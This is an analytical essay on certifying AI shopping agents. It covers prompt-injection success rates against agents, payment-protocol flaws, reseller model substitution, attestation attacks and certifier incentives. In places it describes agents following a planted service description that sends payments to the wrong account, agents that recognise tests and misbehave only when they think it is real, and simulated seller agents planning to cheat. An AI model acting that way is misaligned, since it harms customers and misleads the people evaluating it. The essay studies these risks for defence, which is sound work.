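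Suppose an agent mishandles one product page in 10,000. It has a 97% chance of handling 300 randomly chosen pages correctly, and it would rarely cause trouble at honest shops. But an attacker who finds text that confuses the agent can put that text on his own page, and then the agent may fail on every visit. If a million shoppers use that agent, they are all exposed to the same weakness.

Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 78.6% when the attacker had 200. If the attempts had been independent, about a dozen would have been enough to reach 90%, so some targets must have resisted nearly every attempt while others eventually failed. A certificate that gives a success rate without the number of attempts is hard to interpret.

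Anthropic tests its browser extension with an attacker that tries and combines many known techniques, which is much closer to the real threat than a fixed list of attacks. The test still measures resistance only to techniques that Anthropic knows about, so a new one could quickly make the result obsolete.

### Agents that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the agent can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases in which a model's written reasoning refers to how someone will grade or reward it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations. OpenAI now cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

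Suppose a shopping agent misuses its customer's payment details in 5% of the cases it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the test cases, a certifier who runs 1,000 tests will see about five failures and report a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

Recognising a test doesn't prove that an agent behaves worse elsewhere. An agent might identify a fake shop and do exactly what it would have done in a real one, but a certifier can't tell from the test alone whether it did. The certifier could learn more by hiding test purchases among real ones and checking whether the failure rate changes. This is harder with agents that run on an operator's servers, because the operator may be able to spot the certifier's account.

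### Security flaws around the agent

Even a well-behaved agent relies on software that other people wrote. Two studies from 2026 looked for flaws in the systems that carry agents' payments.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 33 flaws in three platforms: CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents; Fetch.ai's uAgents, a toolkit for building agents; and version 0.2 of AP2, the payment protocol in which users sign mandates.

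| System | Flaws | Where they lie | Fixed, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoralOS | 11, one of them a combination of three others | The software itself | 1 |
| Fetch.ai uAgents | 8 | The software itself | None reported |
| AP2, design | 3 | The specification | None reported |
| AP2, shared code flaws | 8 | Both the Python and Go reference code, or utilities they share | None reported |
| AP2, Python only | 3 | The Python sample. The Go version is correct | None reported |

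The flaws fall into a few familiar types. Some software accepts a registry's answer without checking that it is genuine, or takes a payment address from an untrusted source. Some leaves secrets where others can read them. Some checks who is calling but not what the caller may do, or lets two simultaneous requests use the same approval. The three gaps in AP2's specification concern proof of the user's email address, the freshness of one-time values and limits on who may receive a payment.

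Most of these flaws don't depend on which model the agent uses, so a test of the agent wouldn't find them. Louck argues that the 11 AP2 flaws outside the Python-only group persist in any implementation. That seems right for the three in the specification but too strong for the eight in the code, which a wallet company could avoid by writing its own software. He established most of the AP2 flaws by reading the code, not by attacking a live payment service. Google declined his AP2 reports under its bug-reward programme, and he was still waiting for replies from CoralOS and Fetch.ai when he published.

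Louck also tested one attack that does depend on the model, in which a false service description directs a payment to the wrong account. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the description every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. GPT-4o mini followed it every time, and GPT-4o 68% of the time. A merchant who knew only that an agent ran on a Google model could not have predicted whether it would follow the description.

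Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied AP2 version 0.2 more broadly in *Beyond the Mandate*. They list 48 threats and rate eight of them as high-risk in at least one setup. A threat here is a way something could go wrong, so the 48 can't be added to Louck's 14 flaws. Some of the threats arise from AP2's design, and many from choices that AP2 leaves to developers, such as whether the shopper's agent and the merchant's agent share the same tools. One high-risk threat involves risk information that AP2's reference code passes along unverified.

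Google had published only part of an AP2 system, so the researchers built their own and demonstrated all eight high-risk threats on it. They proposed a defence for each threat but report no fixes by Google. In several demonstrations, every signature was valid but the mandate recorded the wrong purchase, because the attacker had influenced what the agent read before it prepared the mandate.

Security researchers Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera made a similar criticism at the hacking conference DEF CON. In *Poisoned Mandates*, they write that neither AP2 nor two rival protocols, including Visa's, treat a merchant's product description as something an attacker might control. AP2's designers do expect agents to be manipulated, but the spending limits they rely on don't protect a shopper from getting the wrong item for $55.

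Certifiers could use automated tools to find some of these problems. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that detected the threat in 14 of the 18 cases where one was present in their test system. An assessor who relied only on this scanner would have passed some unsafe systems.

### Punishing misconduct afterwards

Supporters of identity checks can accept that the checks don't guarantee good behaviour and still defend them as a way to trace bad orders. A registered key connects a bad order to a company that the network can remove, much as a number plate helps the police find a driver who leaves the scene of an accident. Victims of the order can then claim their money back, and other merchants can look for similar orders.

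The threat of losing a listing can also prevent misconduct. Suppose an operator could cheat its customers out of $11,000 but expects to earn $500,000 from its listing with a card network. Even a 5% chance of losing the listing would cost it $25,000 on average, more than it would gain by cheating. A company set up last week for a few hundred dollars has much less to lose. For the threat to work, a network has to know who owns the company or hold something of value, such as a deposit.

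The penalty must also outlast the agent, so it is better to attach it to a company or a person than to an agent's rating. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), simulated sellers had only their reputations at stake, and all of them planned to cheat when the market was about to end. The study measured plans, not completed frauds, but a dishonest person with a disposable agent has the same incentive to cheat.

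Traceability works less well when the operator meant no harm. An operator whose agent was manipulated by a prompt injection is also a victim, and its name won't lead the merchant to the attacker. Making the operator pay could still help by giving it a reason to choose a more resistant model. If a customer told the agent to cheat, the merchant needs the customer's identity as well as the operator's.

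The records may also omit the company responsible. Aviv and colleagues describe marketplaces in which the signed documents name only the marketplace, even though a smaller seller set the terms. In one of their demonstrations, the log recorded that a payment platform had issued a credential but not which of its merchants had obtained it. To punish misconduct, a network has to require records that identify each party involved.

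A merchant has good reason to prefer registered agents for expensive orders, because the merchant can trace them after a loss. This reason holds even if registered agents make no fewer mistakes than other agents.

### The missing loss rates

Card networks could test that claim by publishing how much merchants and customers lose on purchases by enrolled and unenrolled agents. Neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to have done so. The figures would need to separate fraud, wrong purchases and prompt injection, since a credential might reduce one and have no effect on the others. They would also need to compare similar orders. Otherwise, enrolled agents might show lower losses only because they buy more groceries and fewer concert tickets.

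A network could quickly collect the data for a fair comparison. It would need about 9,400 orders from each group to distinguish a loss rate of 0.5% from one of 0.25%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. It would need more if a few popular agents placed most of the orders, because their mistakes would be correlated.

Merchants that block unenrolled agents never learn how those agents' orders would have turned out. A few merchants could admit a random 5% of these agents, with a limit of $60 an order, and record the results. Certifiers could also publish loss rates for each assurance level and for agents that applied and failed.

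A merchant deciding which agents to admit only needs to know whether enrolled agents cause fewer losses, whatever the reason. A network that claims its checks make agents safer must also show that the checks caused the difference, because large companies with better models may be more likely to enrol. The network could compare the same agents before and after enrolment, or enrol applicants in random order and compare those already admitted with those still waiting.

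## Whether the agent that acts is the one that was certified

Even a fair comparison of loss rates would apply only to the software that placed the orders in the sample. The operator can replace that software the next day without changing the agent's key. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on machine identities, notes that an agent can present correctly issued credentials while running a compromised model.

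### New versions, instructions and tools

The most common cause is a new version of the model. AI companies release models every few months and retire old ones, so an operator that wants to keep the tested version may not be able to. If the operator's software requests a model by a general name, without a version number, it may start receiving the new version without any action by the operator. The change would match an entry on a Profile's invalidation list, but somebody would still have to notice it.

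Instructions are even easier to change. Adding the sentence "prefer shops that pay us a commission" could cost customers money without any change to the code. Tools can change too. If an agent gets its prices from another company's service, that company can rewrite the service without changing its address.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a check for these changes. Just before the agent runs, software compares the model, the code of each approved tool and a hash of the instructions with values recorded when the operator set up the agent. Any mismatch prevents the agent from starting. Changing one word of the instructions changes the hash, so the operator has to leave out parts that vary, such as the date, or the agent would not start.

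The researchers built this check only in a simulation, where it is part of the same program as the agent. A dishonest operator could switch it off, so a merchant would need evidence that the check was running, in a form the operator can't edit.

### A cheaper model behind the same name

The operator may not know which model it is using. Many operators rent a model over the internet, sometimes through a reseller, and a reseller can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model.

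In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which sell access to models from several developers. They trained software to recognise each model's replies to 55 questions, then put the same questions to the gateways. For four well-known models, the software recognised 96% to 98% of replies from the developers' own services. For GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of replies, depending on which of the nine gateways offering the model was tested.

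*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. These resellers don't disclose where they get their models, so the results are weak evidence about large cloud companies. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a match with another model supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it.

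Subtler substitutions, such as replacing a model with a compressed version that is cheaper to run, are harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained software to tell the two apart from their text, and it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. They also ran a statistical test, which flagged a provider that used the compressed model for 20% of its replies about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

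A newer method does better. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, send a provider 200 ordinary prompts and score each reply with their own copy of the advertised model. The score measures how surprising that model finds the words in the reply:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method adjusts for the shift before counting the replies that score above 3. The result counted as evidence of substitution if the number of such replies exceeded a threshold, which ranged from five to eight out of 200 depending on the test.

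The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest endpoints, and far lower for most. When the researchers simulated a provider that used another model for 10% of its replies, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting it almost never detected an older release of the same model, even when that release wrote a quarter of the replies. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

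Suppose 50 of 1,000 resellers use a substitute model for a tenth of their replies. At a detection rate of 69% and the worst false-alarm rate, one audit would flag about 35 dishonest resellers and 66 honest ones. If a reseller had to fail two independent audits to be flagged, the totals would fall to about 24 dishonest resellers and 5 honest ones. A certifier should therefore repeat a failed audit before it suspends a reseller.

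The method also requires the auditor to have a copy of the advertised model, which rules out models that their developers keep private, such as GPT-6 Astra. The auditor needs the model's replies too, but a merchant sees only the order, so the operator or its certifier would have to run the audit.

### Stolen keys and the DigiNotar case

A thief who copies an agent's signing key can place orders that look like the certified agent's. The card network can delete the key from its directory, but only after someone notices and reports the theft. Companies that check signatures for merchants store copies of the directory's keys. If one of them refreshes its copies once a day, the thief's orders can still pass its checks for up to a day after the network deletes the key.

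A break-in at the issuer is worse. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created more than 500 false ones. One, dated 10 July, was for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it didn't warn the public or the browser makers. The Google certificate kept working until 29 August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. By then, an impostor had probably intercepted connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

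Neither Google nor those users had chosen DigiNotar. Browsers trusted hundreds of issuers, and any of them could vouch for any website, so a break-in at one small company put everyone at risk.

DigiNotar couldn't list every certificate the intruder had made, so revoking them one by one wasn't enough. Browser makers had to send out updates that rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates. The Dutch government used those certificates for its services, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give agencies time to replace them. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

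A shop that accepts credentials for agents from 20 issuers takes a similar risk. If each issuer has a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in that year is 18%. The shop can limit the harm by letting each bank vouch only for its own customers. Dropping a large card network's registry would be much harder, because the shop would also turn away every honest agent on the list.

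### Work passed to another agent

Suppose the woman's certified agent asks another company's agent which cartridge fits her filter. The second agent reads a manipulated product page and recommends the wrong one. The certified agent then orders it, and the shop sees only the certified agent's signature.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has this gap too, because its check doesn't cover agents that the request reaches later in other organisations. Reid and colleagues explain that once agents from several organisations work together, no single organisation can control the whole system. A certifier could test an agent with its usual partners, but those can change too.

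A signed record of delegation would help when the second agent places the order itself. The certified agent signs a statement that names the second agent's key, its task, its spending limit and an expiry time. If the second agent passes the work on, it signs a similar statement with limits no wider than its own. The shop can follow the signatures back to the customer and refuse the order if an agent in the chain lacks the required certificate.

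The record is less useful when the second agent only gives advice, since the shop never deals with that agent. In that case, the certified agent's operator should keep the record and take responsibility for the result, as a shop does for its suppliers.

### How hardware attestation works

Some processors can provide evidence about an agent's software that is hard for its operator to fake. They run the software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the computer isn't supposed to be able to read or change. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the example of phones, which use such areas for biometric data. Cloud companies sell the same protection as "confidential computing".

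A certified agent could use it as follows:

1. As the protected area starts, the processor computes a hash of the software and settings it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
2. A checking service sends a fresh random number. The processor puts the number and the measurement in a report and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The service verifies the signature and the number, which rules out an old report. It then compares the measurement with the value that the assessor recorded for the certified version.
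4. If they match, the service releases the agent's signing key to the protected area. Otherwise the agent gets no key and can't sign orders.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes the same kind of measurement, report and comparison for an AI system that helps assess grant applications. If the key is released only when the measurement matches, merchants only need to check an ordinary signature and can leave the hardware checks to the service.

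Cai and colleagues ran a small model on an Nvidia chip and found that the protection slowed its text generation by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with only one.

### What the measurement leaves out

An attestation match shows which code the agent started with, but not whether that code is any good. If the certified version tends to accept the first offer it receives, an agent that passes attestation will tend to do the same.

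The hash is also no use to a merchant who doesn't know what the code does, and most companies keep their code secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes having an auditor inspect the code and tie the findings to the hash. The merchant can then confirm, without seeing the code, that the agent is running the version the auditor inspected.

The measurement describes the software when it starts. The measurement doesn't change if the agent later reads a prompt injection or downloads instructions.

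For many shopping agents, the measurement's largest omission is the model. If the operator's software runs in a protected area but sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, the measurement covers the software but not the replies. The model's provider could attest its own servers. *AI Identity* (2026) also describes SVIP, a technique for showing that a particular model produced a particular output. Without either, the operator has to rely on audits of the replies.

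### Attacks on secure hardware

Researchers have repeatedly shown that attestation reports can be false. In October 2025 a team with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. In some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). Anyone with such a key could sign a false report about which software is running.

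AMD says it plans no fix because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel (2025) took the same position. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that this hardware is supposed to protect against precisely such physical access. In September 2026, another team with brief physical access showed that an untrusted machine could pass Intel's check (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

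Other attacks need control of the server's software but no tampering with its memory chips. Tom's Hardware reports that a flaw disclosed in April 2026 let a malicious cloud company forge AMD's reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released and planned fixes. In November researchers made the report on a malicious program describe a harmless program instead. AMD had already produced firmware for that flaw and planned a further update for server makers in December, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

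A customer's software can also verify a genuine server but send its data to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research in which this happened. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the server's attestation report to the connection, and none prevented it.

How much these findings matter depends on who controls the machine. An operator that owns its servers has physical access to them and is also the party a merchant wants to check, so its reports deserve limited trust. An operator that rents servers from a large cloud company would need the company's help to fake a report, or would have to break in. Certifiers could therefore require certified agents to run on rented machines, though this would exclude hobbyists who run agents on a computer at home.

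### Companies that passed and were then breached

Card companies have long experience with assessments that describe a business's security on a single date. Their security standard, PCI DSS, applies to businesses that handle card numbers, and the largest must be assessed every year. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, and thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it that November and December. The payment processor Heartland passed in April 2008 but announced the following January that thieves had been inside its systems. They had taken data on roughly 130 million cards.

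Visa argued in 2009 that no company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may well be true, since a company can pass an assessment in April and drop a control in May. But the companies that relied on Heartland's assessment had no way to see such a lapse. And if every breach is taken as proof that the company wasn't compliant, no breach can be evidence that the standard itself is inadequate.

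The supermarket chain Hannaford passed a security assessment in February 2008, during a theft that had begun the previous December. The assessment missed a problem that already existed, so more frequent assessments of the same kind might not have helped.

These cases show that a yearly pass is weak evidence that a company meets the standard on any particular day. The standard may still be useful, since many companies passed and had no known breach.

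### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Stolen credentials, once they expire | Anything the issuer doesn't check at renewal | Agents stop if the issuer is offline for too long |
| Automatic suspension on change | New versions, instructions and tools | Changes on other companies' servers | Honest agents wait for a retest |
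| Repeat testing | Worse behaviour, whatever the cause | Small changes, and changes between tests | Test purchases and staff |
| Records of delegation | Uncertified agents that place orders | Agents that only give advice | Every company must use the same format |

Websites have moved towards short-lived certificates. Browsers often accept a certificate when they can't reach the service that lists revoked ones, so revocation can fail when someone is interfering with the connection. A browser can check whether a certificate has expired without contacting that service. In 2025 the issuers and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026.

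Short-lived credentials achieve little if the issuer renews them all automatically. They work best when renewal depends on a check, such as whether the measurement still matches the certified version.

Repeat testing is the only remedy in the table that checks an agent's behaviour, but it can be slow. Suppose an update raises an agent's rate of wrong orders from 0.5% to 2%. By the rule of three, the updated agent would usually place at least one wrong order in 150 test purchases, but the old version would also do so about 53% of the time. The tester would need several hundred more purchases to tell the two versions apart with confidence.

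### An update on a Tuesday

Suppose an assessor certified version 4.1 of a shopping agent on 2 March 2026. At 2 p.m. on 10 November, the operator installs version 4.2, which uses a cheaper model and gets 2% of orders wrong instead of 0.5%. The model runs on attested servers, so the attestation measurement covers it. Some shops rely on a one-year certificate. Others require a one-day credential, which the issuer renews at 6 a.m. each day if the measurement matches the certified version.

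| Time | Shop relying on the yearly certificate | Shop relying on the one-day credential |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Valid, and version 4.1 is running | Valid, and version 4.1 is running |
| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | Still valid, though version 4.2 is now running | Still valid, though version 4.2 is now running |
| Wednesday, 6 a.m. | Still valid | Expired. The issuer found a mismatch and refused to renew |
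| Friday, noon | Still valid, and nobody has tested version 4.2 | Valid again. Version 4.2 failed a retest, and the operator went back to 4.1 |
| 2 March 2027 | Expires | Renewed each morning while the measurement matches |

If the agent places 10,000 orders a day, version 4.2 adds 150 wrong orders a day. With the one-day credential, shops would accept about 100 extra wrong orders before 6 a.m. on Wednesday. With the yearly certificate, they could accept about 16,800 by March, unless complaints exposed the problem first.

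A drawback of the one-day credential is that shops would treat the agent as unknown for 54 hours, even though 98% of its orders would have been correct. A shop that lets unknown agents spend up to $60 would still sell the cartridge. The operator could have avoided the interruption by submitting version 4.2 for testing before installing it.

Automatic suspension could close the 16-hour gap between the update and the renewal. The operator's release software would notify the issuer at 2 p.m., but the suspension would help only shops that check the agent's status with every order.

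If the agent instead used a model on another company's servers, replacing that model wouldn't change the measurement of the operator's software, so the issuer would renew the credential on Wednesday and every morning after that. The shop would see a valid credential each day until a repeat test or customers' complaints revealed the change.

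## Whether certifiers will turn away bad agents

The issuer that refused to renew the credential for version 4.2 may have turned away a paying customer. Applicants usually pay for their own certification, and one that fails can go to a more lenient certifier next time. Card networks have another reason to be lenient, because they earn money when purchases go through and an agent they reject will probably make fewer purchases.

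A certifier that passed every applicant would presumably lose its reputation eventually, but the history of an earlier kind of certificate suggests this can take many years.

### Websites with a TRUSTe seal

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it. For about half a million of the most popular websites, he compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically.

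SiteAdvisor gave a different email address to each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman treated a site as untrustworthy if SiteAdvisor rated it badly. He applied the same test to sites with a rival seal, BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau.

| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Share | Share among sites without it |
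|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with forms and downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so Edelman repeated the comparison among those sites alone, and the TRUSTe sites still did worse.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe also had a fair defence. Its rules set no limit on how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. But a shopper who saw the seal on a registration page probably took it to mean the site was safe in general, and a merchant could easily misread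 a card network's approval of an agent in the same way.

TRUSTe's enforcement record is harder to defend. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnLine's better results suggest that stricter checks work, but they rest on three bad sites and aren't statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate went against BBBOnLine, but that isn't significant either. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants when it had issued only 631 certificates, and it later stopped accepting new applicants to its privacy programme.

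If a seal is worthless, users should learn to ignore it and sites should stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived because users learned slowly. TRUSTe began with reputable companies, whose reputations made the seal valuable to less trustworthy sites that joined later. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006.

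Merchants should learn faster than shoppers did, because they can count their losses on each agent's orders. But if the first agents to enrol with a card network come mostly from well-known companies, the early loss figures will look better than later ones.

### How a certifier can refuse half the bad applicants and still mislead

TRUSTe's results are an example of adverse selection, in which worse applicants seek a certificate more often than better ones. An established company may not need a certificate to win customers' trust, while an operator with something to hide may need one badly.

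Suppose 100 of 1,000 shopping agents are bad, meaning that a merchant who knew everything about them would refuse them. Of the bad agents, 80% apply for a certificate and half of those pass. Only 20% of the good agents apply, and 95% of those pass.

| Group | Bad agents | Good agents | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Applicants | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Certified | 40 | 171 | 19% |
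| Uncertified | 60 | 729 | 7.6% |

A merchant that admitted only certified agents would do worse than one that admitted only uncertified agents. The certifier's tests reduce the share of bad agents from 31% of applicants to 19% of those certified, but that reduction is too small to make up for the poor quality of the applicants.

This certifier refuses 49 of 260 applicants, or 19%, which is more than TRUSTe's 12%. A certifier therefore can't show that its certificate is useful by citing how many applicants it turns away.

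Edelman derives a simple test. A certificate is good news about an agent only if good agents are more likely than bad ones to hold it:

P(certified | good) > P(certified | bad)

The left side is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 and the right side is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, so the certificate fails. In the next table, only the share of bad applicants that pass changes.

| Bad applicants that pass | Bad share of certified agents | Bad share of uncertified agents |
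|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 7.6% |
| 23.75% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 11.2% |

The merchant learns nothing from the certificate if the certifier approves 23.75% of bad applicants. The certifier has to refuse more than three-quarters of them before its approval counts in an agent's favour.

A change in who applies can have the same effect. If all 1,000 agents applied and the tests stayed the same, 5.5% of certified agents would be bad, compared with 53% of the rest. A certificate is more informative when shops require it, because honest agents then have to apply too. This is a drawback of keeping certification optional, as some supporters of user choice want.

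Nobody has published the real application rates. Bad operators will have more reason to apply if merchants follow Mastercard's advice and skip 3-D Secure for verified agents.

### A trial with auditors in Gujarat

The calculation treats the certifier's pass rates as fixed, but they may depend on who pays the assessor. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting factories to submit an audit each year, and the factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, conducted with the state regulator, that tested another arrangement.

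The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers made four changes for the others:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
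- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The old system was badly corrupt. Its auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but when engineers repeated the readings, only 41% met it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below its estimated cost, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

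Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%. Average pollution at the factories fell by 0.21 standard deviations. It fell most at the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they still found higher pollution readings under the new one. The firms' incentives therefore seem to have mattered more than which firms took part.

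Gujarat's existing rules for auditors looked strict but achieved little when hardly anyone checked the readings. An audit firm could serve the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports. Certifiers of agents may also threaten to remove dishonest assessors, but merchants would want to know how the certifiers plan to catch them.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforced one another. Without re-checks, for example, a factory could still have bribed the auditor assigned to it.

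Agents are also harder to judge than smoke, because an engineer can compare a smoke reading with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but there is no agreed limit for how often a shopping agent may make a poor purchase. Two honest assessors could disagree about the same agent, so a certifier would need to specify the tests and pass marks before it could punish an assessor for inaccuracy.

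### Disputed reports in the software industry

Software companies have had their own dispute about certification. Many give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses the company's security controls. Delve, an American startup, sold software that automated much of the work of obtaining these reports.

In 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client alleged that the AI startup Delve had fabricated compliance reports and used auditors that were fronts for foreign certification mills. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve's founders deny this and call it a "coordinated smear campaign". The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. According to Inc., the allegations included identical audit reports for different clients, which Delve attributed to standard industry templates.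 Several clients announced they were moving to rivals.

These are allegations, and similar wording doesn't prove that nobody did the work. But the American Institute of CPAs, which has partnered with AIUC to certify AI agents, is concerned about the wider market. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which doesn't mention Delve, describes accounting firms that rely too heavily on outside software platforms. The institute has told accountants who review other firms' work to look for risk assessments, sample sizes and tests that are identical across clients. If reviewers suspect a problem, they may compare about five reports signed by different partners.

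The same comparison would help with agents. If ten shopping agents with different models and tools had identical test results, an outsider would have good reason to ask for the logs.

### An outside assessor that criticised the evidence

An assessor can also publicly criticise the company it assesses. In October 2026 the non-profit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

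The review shows how much a simple pass can leave out, though it did not concern shopping. If METR had issued only a certificate marked "low risk", readers would have learned its conclusion but not its doubts about the evidence. Those doubts matter more as models improve, because assessors will be less able to cite a model's limited abilities as evidence of low risk. A certifier of agents should therefore publish its assessor's reasons along with the result.

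The terms of the review were less reassuring than its content. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have removed passages or blocked publication, though it did neither. If assessors generally agree to such terms, the public will not see the reviews that companies block, so the published ones will give too favourable a picture.

METR had better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

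According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

### Who pays the certifiers of agents

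Operators that want an AIUC-1 certificate hire the firm that audits them, much as Gujarat's factories did. AIUC accredits those firms, so it could discipline a lenient one, but it also benefits when more companies seek the certificate. Its insurance business could make it stricter, because an insurer that has to pay when an agent fails has good reason to refuse a bad one, unless it passes most of the risk to somebody else.

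The Agent Reliability Profile's rules on independent assessors are still unsettled. If operators choose and pay their Level 3 assessors, the scheme will have the same weakness as the old system in Gujarat.

The card networks' arrangements are harder to assess. Visa hasn't said whether it charges agents for approval, but even if enrolment is free, Visa gains from the purchases that follow. Neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to publish how many applicants it refuses or how many agents it later removes. A merchant may notice that a key has disappeared from a network's directory, but won't learn whether the operator cheated its customers or closed down.

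### Whether card networks have enough to lose

Supporters of registries reply that a card network, unlike TRUSTe, has a famous name to protect and loses money to fraud on its cards.

The argument about money depends on who bears the losses. Suppose a network earns 10 cents on each order and an agent places a million orders a year, bringing the network $100,000. If 2% of the orders are wrong and each costs somebody $55, the losses total $1.1 million. The network still gains by admitting the agent unless it bears more than about 9% of those losses.

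Visa and Mastercard would usually bear much less than that, because most losses fall on merchants, card issuers and customers. American Express has more at stake because it issues many of its own cards and has promised to cover some agents' errors. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for American Express but weak for Visa and Mastercard.

Reputation gives all three networks a reason to be careful, but only if people connect losses with the network's approval. A woman who receives the wrong cartridge will probably blame the agent or the shop. DigiNotar's reputation collapsed only after an outsider noticed one of its false certificates. A merchant can notice a lax network more easily than a shopper can, because it can compare losses on agents that different networks have approved. It can then withdraw fast checkout from the group with the worst losses. If merchants keep the records, this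 threat should worry a network more than bad publicity.

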